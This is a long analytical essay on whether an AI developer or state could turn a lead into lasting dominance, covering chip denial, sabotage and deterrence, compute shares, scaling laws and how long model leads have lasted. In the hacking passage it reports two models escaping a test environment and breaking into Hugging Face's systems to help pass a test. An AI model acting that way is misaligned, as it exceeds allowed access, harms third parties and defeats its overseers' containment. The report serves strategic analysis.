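The denial figures come from a test of what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" represents restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. The strong version cuts β and μ by 30 per cent, tightens the hardware bottleneck and subtracts 0.06 from λ₁. This turns a positive λ₁ negative only if λ₁ started below 0.06, which is true of about an eighth of the positive range. The poor result in explosion cases therefore partly reflects the strength Sytsma chose for the intervention.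 The good result in the other cases rests on about 80 runs, and "averted" means only that the gap stayed below a hundredfold until year 20. Even in its strong form, a milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets averted less than 1 per cent of hundredfold gaps in explosion cases and 19 per cent in the rest.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion fits the explosion cases, where very early strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps. It fits the other cases less well, because moving from weak to strong denial at the same point raises the success rate from 30 to 93 per cent.

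He also does not explain how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such restrictions. Under today's chip controls, the leader, the United States, restricts the follower, China. A poorer follower would need to control something the leader could not replace, such as a stage of chip manufacturing.

Extending the argument from economies to companies is another weak point. A follower company can raise money from investors who expect it to recover, so its hardware budget depends less on its current income than a country's does. It can also hire the leader's staff. But a company can go bankrupt and disappear, which economies do not. Sytsma, writing about DeepSeek, points out that a follower that matches the leader's models may still trail in deployment and infrastructure. This applies to both countries and companies, so a small capability gap does not guarantee a small income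 gap for either.

Sytsma also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. A developer that lost control of its AI in an intelligence explosion would not be dominant. In his analysis, the leader also never attacks the follower or deliberately shuts it out.

### How a leader could shut rivals out

Military dominance would exclude rivals most thoroughly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them. They mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, and think such a state might even escape nuclear deterrence.

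In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a capability lead would be hard to turn into lasting dominance. To destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, the leader would need an enormous number of things to go right on the first attempt, with no chance to rehearse. The rival could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys and make some decisions at random. If the leader built a perfect missile shield, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Even a brilliant weapon design would be useless without factories to make it and troops trained to use it.

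Fearon makes a good case that a lead in AI would not soon allow one nuclear power to conquer another, though he admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. His argument is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, and not at all reassuring for rival companies. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that a state might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

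A developer with a lead in hacking could damage rivals' computing clusters or steal their research. According to Conger's *Autonomous Threat*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The models had inferred that the library might help them pass the test. If they could do this without being told to attack the company, a deliberate attack on a rival developer is probably feasible.

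Keeping such an advantage looks harder. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its cybersecurity model, Mythos, in April 2026. OpenAI soon offered one of its own, and Google had announced another by late July. The three models may differ a lot in ability, so this is only rough evidence that the lead was short. A company that sabotaged its competitors would also be committing serious crimes, so sabotage is a more realistic option for governments.

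Governments have already restricted access to chips to hold rivals back. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, published in Transformer, reports leaked comments by Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of DeepSeek, which faces American chip restrictions. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all its Chinese AI customers, and Liang thought the shortage would last at least three more years.

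Another Chinese company, Moonshot, had just released Kimi K3, which alarmed officials in Washington even though it still trailed the best American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said Moonshot had almost certainly used advanced Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. US export controls made it harder for Chinese companies to catch up but did not prevent it.

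A company acting alone would find it harder to keep chips from its rivals. It can place huge orders years ahead, but chipmakers have a reason to keep several customers, because a single buyer could dictate prices. Customers are also hard to keep from rivals. Long contracts and products built around one model would help a leader, especially if Sytsma's flywheel is strong, since rivals would then lose data as well as revenue. But customers who can switch models without rebuilding everything have little reason to stay with a developer that falls behind. Shutting rivals out in these ways probably works best for a leader that already has the best model, and it would do little to restore a lost lead.

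### How rivals could respond

Stealing the leader's model may be the fastest way to catch up. A model's weights are a file, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal one under current security if it wanted to (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*). The United States lacks a clear policy on how it would respond to a theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls this a significant gap and proposes that the government commit in advance to specific penalties, such as sanctions.

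However, a stolen model starts to go out of date immediately, and when progress is fast it soon falls far behind. The thief can keep up only by stealing again or by using the copy for its own research, which requires a number of chips comparable to the leader's. AI might also improve cyberdefence enough to make further thefts impossible. For a company without spies, distillation is the nearest substitute for theft. Transformer notes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's performance came from distillation rather than the company's own ideas.

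Rivals that cannot catch up might try to hold the leader back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI would face sabotage by its rivals. The threat of sabotage should discourage such bids. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that fully autonomous AI research, with huge numbers of AIs designing their successors, should be one of the triggers for sabotage.

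They have good reasons to think that states could do this. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Intelligence agencies and military hackers also already prepare this kind of operation as part of their normal work.

One argument against sabotage is that a rival would find it hard to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI improves in small steps, none as unmistakable as a missile launch, and that developers might hide their progress. Sabotage might also fail, since a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. The saboteur also risks retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could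 reasonably decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

Better defences for AI projects could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* warns that if these projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

A further objection, from the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues, is that the threat of sabotage gives a determined leader no reason to stop. They argue that a state loses its project whether it halts the work or is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the leader, because protecting its data centres would take money and effort. This is plausible, but slowing the leader is a more modest benefit than deterring it, and followers would still need a way to use the extra time.

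Researchers disagree about how much time rivals would have. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that autonomous research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. They respond that most projections give months to years. If the higher estimates of r are right, rivals would have little time to react. If r is close to 1, they would have much longer to notice what was happening, provided the leader did not keep its best model secret.

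*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* raises a more theoretical objection. In a nuclear standoff, each side hesitates to strike because the other could still retaliate. The paper's model has no such restraint for AI, because the winner gains absolute dominance and the follower can no longer hurt it. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that saboteurs act before the leader has won, so they do not need to retaliate afterwards. Fearon's argument also suggests that a nuclear-armed follower would keep some power to retaliate. Neither reply settles whether the follower would recognise the danger in time.

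A leader could use the same methods to hold back its rivals. It might have better cyberweapons and more spare data centres, in which case an exchange of sabotage would widen its lead. It could also try to persuade rivals that they did not need to attack it. *Demonstrating Restraint (2026)* examines ways to do this, such as building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour. For this to work, rivals would have to believe that the leader could not quietly change those rules later.

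An alliance of followers that pooled their clusters would be less dangerous and could work quickly. But its members would have to decide who controlled the resulting model, and each could be tempted to leave if the leader offered it cheap access. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for distinguishing military AI from civilian AI. Members could gain access to valuable government contracts, and outsiders might lose it. The leader would probably be a member, so the cartel could restrain the leader's military use of AI, but it could also put new competitors at a disadvantage.

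Governments can also act without matching the leader's technology, by changing the law, taking over a company or forcing it to share its model. In July 2026, according to Transformer, two members of Congress introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the American government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A government with such powers could act within days if it knew about the problem, but it might not know if a developer used the model only internally. A commercial lead also would not necessarily count as a catastrophic risk. The government might even protect the leader to keep the country ahead of foreign rivals.

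The follower's government could instead pay for more hardware, but in the figures Sytsma collected, data centres take from 15 months to five and a half years to build, and chip factories take from two and a half to six and a half years. New hardware would arrive soon enough to interrupt a reinvestment loop that takes 14 years to produce a hundredfold gap, but usually too late in an explosion that made progress ten times faster within a year and a half.

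A follower may also choose to stay behind for a while and concentrate on surviving. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend greater resilience as an alternative to an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. RAND has also argued that firms or nations that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they better withstood the accidents and disruption that the race caused. If Fearon is right, being poorer would not expose a nuclear-armed state to conquest, so waiting seems reasonable for such a state. A company would have to persuade its investors to keep paying for chips while it waited.

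## How computing power is distributed and what a larger cluster buys

AI developers need chips both to pull ahead and to catch up. The argument in Anthropic's pitch deck depends on the assumption that one developer could have far more chips than anyone else. Most public estimates of how many chips each developer has come from Epoch AI, which bases them on company disclosures, financial filings, satellite images and press reports.

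### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equal to around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent, and their share had been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises a newer estimate, based on customs records, that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. The two estimates can both be right because the newer one counts chips by location rather than by owner.

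The number of chips a frontier developer owns is a poor guide to how much computing power it can use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips from cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips but need many of them for other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Google also rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer was using in December 2025.

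| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

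The last column assumes that the equivalent of 16 million H100 chips was running worldwide. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 per cent of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and the five used 51 per cent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply and the five together at probably less than half.

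OpenAI's figure is the most reliable, because the company disclosed its total electrical capacity (1.9 gigawatts) and Epoch AI could use that to estimate its number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gave nearly the same answer, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic's figure starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which suggests an even lower number. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

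The totals also don't separate research compute from compute used to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. If Anthropic's research share was 60 per cent, it had about 710,000 H100-equivalents for research against OpenAI's 870,000. OpenAI would then have had 22 per cent more research compute than Anthropic, compared with 46 per cent more compute in total. There are no comparable public figures for the other three.

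### How fast the shares are changing

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. The world's total compute tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share was rising, and Anthropic's probably was too. In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five.

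Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the result depends heavily on how much faster the pair grows than the world. If the pair grew only 15 per cent faster, instead of 33 per cent, the first doubling would take five years. Spending on AI hardware and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading developers used most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling only if that spending more than doubled every year.

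If the projection came true, it would mainly make it harder for other developers to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, without putting either of those two ahead of the other. This fits the narrow reading of the pitch deck, in which only newcomers are shut out.

Newer figures suggest that Anthropic is catching up with OpenAI in spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president had said that his company would spend $50 billion over the year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. On those figures, Anthropic's spending had risen from 42 per cent of OpenAI's to roughly 80 per cent. The stock figures for December 2025 are already badly out of date. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips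 equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI had been using in total nine months earlier.

Anthropic's expansion also shows that a company can get chips long before it has the income to pay for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Outside investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in loans. Google promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if the data-centre company that Anthropic rents from stopped paying. Google owns one of Anthropic's main competitors, but it also earns money when Anthropic uses its chips. The lenders, however, were betting on a company whose revenue was growing very fast, and they might not do the same for one that was falling behind.

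### The largest data centres

The largest operating AI data centre by power is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing equipment could draw 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824. About one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the true order could be different.

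Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity, because its chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives its capacity as 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August, while its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 1.5 million in November. The lower figure fits better with another November estimate, which gives Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, which would put Colossus 2 at just under 1.2 million. The runner-up, Abilene, has 1.02 million, so Colossus 2 is between 9 and 47 per cent larger, depending on the figure, which is not enough to make it dominant.

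The largest AI data centre has usually been overtaken soon. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the top position passed back and forth between New Carlisle, a Microsoft site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus, and none of them kept it for four months at a stretch. Colossus 2 may keep it longer, because Epoch AI projects that the next site to overtake it will be a Google data centre due in October 2027, but construction schedules change often.

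### What scaling laws say about a compute advantage

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and researchers call its average error the *loss*. The loss falls as a small power of compute:

loss ∝ C^(−α),

where C is the compute used in training and α is a small positive number. Early measurements on language models, around 2020, put α near 0.05. At that value, doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, which is a cut of about 3.4 per cent. Ten times the compute cuts it by 11 per cent, and halving it takes about a million times as much. The exponent of 0.05 is now mainly of historical interest, because it came from much smaller models and developers have since changed how they divide compute between model size and data. The general pattern has held up better: each further percentage cut requires multiplying compute again.

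A cut of 3.4 per cent in the loss is small, but small reductions in error can matter a great deal on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed 82 per cent of the time. We therefore can't tell from the loss how much a compute advantage matters.

It is easier to ask how long a follower needs to reach the compute that the leader has now. If frontier compute grows by a factor g each year and the leader has k times as much as the follower, the answer in months is

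12 × ln(k) / ln(g).

When compute grows fourfold a year, a twofold advantage amounts to a six-month lead. The exponent α cancels out, so the lead is the same whether the gains from compute are large or small.

| Compute advantage | Ratio | Months at 2.5× a year | Months at 4× | Months at 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI over Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
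| Any twofold advantage | 2 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI over SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 2.8 | 13.6 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Colossus 2 over Huawei's Horinger, November 2026 | 14 | 35 | 23 | 20 |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. The amount of new compute sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the leading developers may have to slow to roughly that rate once they use most of the world's chips. Slower growth would make every existing advantage last longer, so a slowdown in chip production would help whoever was ahead when it began.

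The table assumes that developers use equally good methods and devote the same share of their compute to training. If methods improve and spread, followers catch up sooner. For example, if shared improvements triple what everyone gets from each chip every year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and a twofold advantage gives a lead of a little over three months.

By this measure, no frontier developer had a dominant stock of compute at the end of 2025. A developer could get one most quickly by reallocating existing chips. Google had roughly 4 million H100-equivalents running. If it had given them all to DeepMind, DeepMind would have had 2.3 times as much compute as OpenAI, a gap equal to about seven months of growth at a fourfold annual rate, and Anthropic would have lost much of its supply. OpenAI could have doubled its research compute by shutting down its products, a gain equal to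 about six months of growth at the same rate. Google would have had to break contracts and hurt its advertising business, and OpenAI would have lost the revenue that pays for its chips, so neither is likely to do this unless it thinks a short lead would be decisive.

### How much of a lead comes from compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. The compute of frontier models grew about 5,000-fold over the period covered, so this result mostly explains why recent models beat old ones. Two rivals in the same year might differ in compute by a factor of 1.5, which a better method can easily outweigh, so the rival with more chips won't necessarily have the better model. The paper also attributes 14 to 18 per cent of performance differences across all models to the company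 that made them, including its data, engineering and private methods.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a compute advantage will eventually stop mattering much. Some of a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, is unavoidable because text can't be predicted perfectly. A leader can at best eliminate the rest, so its advantage in loss can't exceed the avoidable loss the follower still has. That amount shrinks towards zero as the follower's compute grows, even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster.

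The argument is sound for loss, but convergence could take a long time. With α at 0.05 and compute growing fourfold a year, the follower's avoidable loss takes ten years to halve. With α at 0.15 it takes a little over three years, which is still long compared with most forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Whether the gap must close also depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, must eventually converge. The length of the tasks a model can complete has no maximum, so a gap on that measure need not close.

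Progress has sped up since developers began to put more compute into post-training and longer reasoning. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on many tests, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards correct answers, also has diminishing returns, but they follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the share of problems a model solves as an S-shaped function of compute that levels off at a ceiling. In a simple version of this curve, doubling compute from the midpoint raises a model from 50 to 67 per cent of the possible gain. Doubling it from ten times the midpoint adds only about four percentage points, from 91 to 95. Extra compute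 therefore helps a developer most in the middle of the curve. Near the ceiling, a better training method or harder problems would help more.

The researchers could predict the results of long runs from their early stages, so a follower can learn a lot about a method without paying for the full run. But they found that some methods that looked better in small runs became worse in large ones. A developer with a big cluster can check directly whether a method is still better in large runs.

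The computing power used to run a model follows a similar pattern. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes steady gains over a wide range, followed by diminishing returns. One technique is to have a model attempt a problem many times and use a checker to pick a correct answer. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts succeed 65 per cent of the time, twenty 88 per cent and forty 98.5 per cent, so the second doubling adds less than half as much as the first. A company with more chips gains little from further attempts at an easy problem, but it can serve more customers or run more AI researchers at once.

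These curves cover only levels of compute that developers have already reached. They don't show whether AI could take over all of a developer's research at some higher level, or what that level would be. If there is such a threshold, even an advantage of about three months, like OpenAI's over Anthropic in the table, could matter much more near it.

### Colossus 2 and the standing of Grok

SpaceXAI is the obvious test of whether the largest cluster produces the best model. The company makes the Grok models, and its first Colossus site was the world's largest AI data centre from September 2024 to June 2025. Grok 4's training run is still the largest with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 times what Anthropic had planned for Claude-Next. Larger runs may well have taken place since, but there is little public data on the training of recent closed models.

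These advantages have not put Grok in front. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162 (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*). By November, newer models from the same two companies held the top two places (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Meta, whose Prometheus site also held the capacity record twice in the first half of 2026, had no model in the top two either. Anthropic, which uses the New Carlisle site, did have one, but its stock of compute was only the third largest at the end of 2025.

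Colossus 2 is a weaker test than it looks. It reached its August size only in mid-June 2026, and a model trained on the whole site would need months of pre-training and post-training before release. SpaceXAI also shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding tools, and the public figures don't show how much is left for Grok. In total compute, SpaceXAI was probably last of the five developers at the end of 2025. Its record is good evidence that owning the largest site is not enough to put a developer ahead, but it doesn't show what a developer with several times everyone else's compute could do.

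In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent its competitor Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Anthropic could afford this because it had better models, and demand for them had raised its annualised revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

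## How long leads between developers have lasted

OpenAI and Anthropic have each been clearly ahead of everyone else at times, but owning the largest cluster did not put SpaceXAI ahead. OpenAI led with GPT-4 in March 2023, and rivals needed almost a year to match it. OpenAI led again with its first reasoning models in late 2024, and rivals matched the full model, o1, in about three months. Anthropic led with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and rivals matched that in about three months too. These figures depend heavily on which rival is counted and what "matched" means.

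### What counts as catching up

Epoch AI's capabilities index allows the longest comparison. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. When comparing countries, Epoch AI treats models that score within one point of each other as equal. The table below applies the same rule to index scores.

The index relies on item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. In the simplest version, which CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, uses in its own evaluations, a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

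p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

Researchers find the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. This puts all the models on one scale, even if their results come from different tasks.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) distinguishes between backward-looking and forward-looking gaps in months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which is what a time lead means. The two are equal if the follower retraces the leader's path at the same speed. If the leader has just made a jump that is hard to copy, the forward-looking gap is longer, and nobody can measure it until the follower reaches that level. Most published figures are backward-looking, but the table measures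 the forward-looking gap from each model's release.

| Leader's model | What counts as matching it | Rival and date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Developers' published test scores | Gemini Ultra, February 2024 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | Index, Chinese models only | May 2024 | 14 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | Index | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |
| o1 (December 2024) | Index | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3 |
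| o1 | Index, DeepSeek only | Updated R1, May 2025 | 6 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Completing a simulated network attack at least once | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 0.5 |
| Mythos Preview | Index (estimated) | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview | Index, Chinese models only | Forecast for December 2026 to June 2027 | 9–14 |

### Three leads and how they ended

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the longest lead. Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the public in February and March 2024 with published scores above GPT-4's original ones. OpenAI had improved GPT-4 in the meantime, so its rivals had caught up with the original model but were still behind OpenAI.

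OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. It kept the training method secret and hid most of the models' intermediate steps from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, along with its weights and a description of how it was trained. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137 for o1-mini.

People still disagree about whether R1 matched the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, which would mean that DeepSeek caught up in six weeks. But o1 scored 143 on the index, four points more than R1. DeepSeek came within a point of o1 only with an update in May 2025, nearly six months after o1's release. Anthropic had already come that close in February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

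Mythos Preview is harder to compare with other models because Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations and published scores on its own version of the index. scaling01 converted these scores to Epoch AI's scale and estimates that Mythos would score 161, with a range of 158 to 166. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos, scored 158, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 in July. Given the range for Mythos, OpenAI might have matched it with GPT-5.5 in April, or might have needed the model after Sol, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166.

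Anthropic's lead was larger in hacking, the ability that had led it to restrict Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found Mythos seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the same trend. Commentators who had called the two models equal were relying on results from an early version of Mythos or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

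The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos and GPT-5.5 on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out an entire attack by itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos completed a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos also completed a second network three times, which no model had done before. By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. Some of these may have been later models from Anthropic, Mythos's developer, so the test doesn't show exactly when a rival matched Mythos.

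Chinese developers had not caught up by then. A joint British and American evaluation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, just over three months after the announcement of Mythos. But on average it got only to step 17, while the best American models got past step 28. In a separate test with 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did for about 20 of the flaws. The lead therefore looks much shorter when measured by whether a rival has done something at all than by whether it can do it reliably.

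### The gaps in 2026

The leading American developers are close together. OpenAI took first place on the index from Google in December 2025, Google regained it in February, OpenAI took it back in March, Anthropic took it with Mythos in April, and OpenAI returned to first in July. Anthropic held it longest, for three months, and several of the leads were smaller than the error in the scores. In September, OpenAI's best model was two points ahead of Anthropic's, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 in April, about what Anthropic's best model had scored in February.

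The time rivals take to match the best model has changed little since GPT-4's lead ended. In 2025, Google came within a point of OpenAI's o3 in under two months and passed GPT-5 in a little over three. The lag for Mythos was similar, at three months.

The figures for open-weight models (those anyone can download) and for Chinese models describe nearly the same thing, because most leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

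| Comparison | Measured by | Period or model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed, general | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Open and closed, general | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Open and closed, hacking | AISI | Most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| Open and closed, hacking | AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 |
| Open and closed, hacking | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |
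| China and US, general | Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| China and US, general | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| China and US, general | CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| China and US, general | scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4–5 |

The last four rows are not evidence of a steady narrowing. Each of the three figures from 2026 compares a new Chinese model with the American frontier around the time of the model's release, when the gap is smallest. Epoch AI's average of seven months also includes the weeks before each release, when the gap was growing. Kimi K3's four to five months falls within the range of 4 to 14 that Epoch AI had already observed. The general gap between open and closed models has, if anything, widened slightly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does show a narrowing in hacking, but AISI warns that the results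 do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos made. Epoch AI's later figure for GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, suggests that the narrowing may not have continued.

The four-month gap between open and closed models also depends on the definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model's estimated capability had to be higher than the closed model's, the gap would be six months.

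The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, put V4 Pro eight months behind, level with GPT-5. V4 Pro scored between 96 and 97 per cent on mathematics competitions, but only 44 per cent on a private programming test on which GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

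CAISI's approach is more reliable because developers can train their models for public tests. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If this applied fully to Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap would be close to eight months.

Claims that China has caught up usually rest on other measures. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in a comparison of web page design. On the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights everyday programming and office tasks, scaling01 puts Kimi K3 only one to two months behind. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind a model OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

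Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between the two countries "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. A percentage lead in score is a poor measure of how long catching up takes. On Epoch AI's index, an eight-point lead is only about 5 per cent of the leader's score, but closing it takes roughly half a year at the recent rate of progress.

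### How followers keep up

A follower benefits from knowing what worked. When OpenAI released o1, rivals learned that training models to reason at length was worth the money, even though OpenAI had kept the method secret. DeepSeek then published a method that worked, so later followers could start from there. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change employers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and an experienced researcher knows which experiments failed, information that almost nobody publishes.

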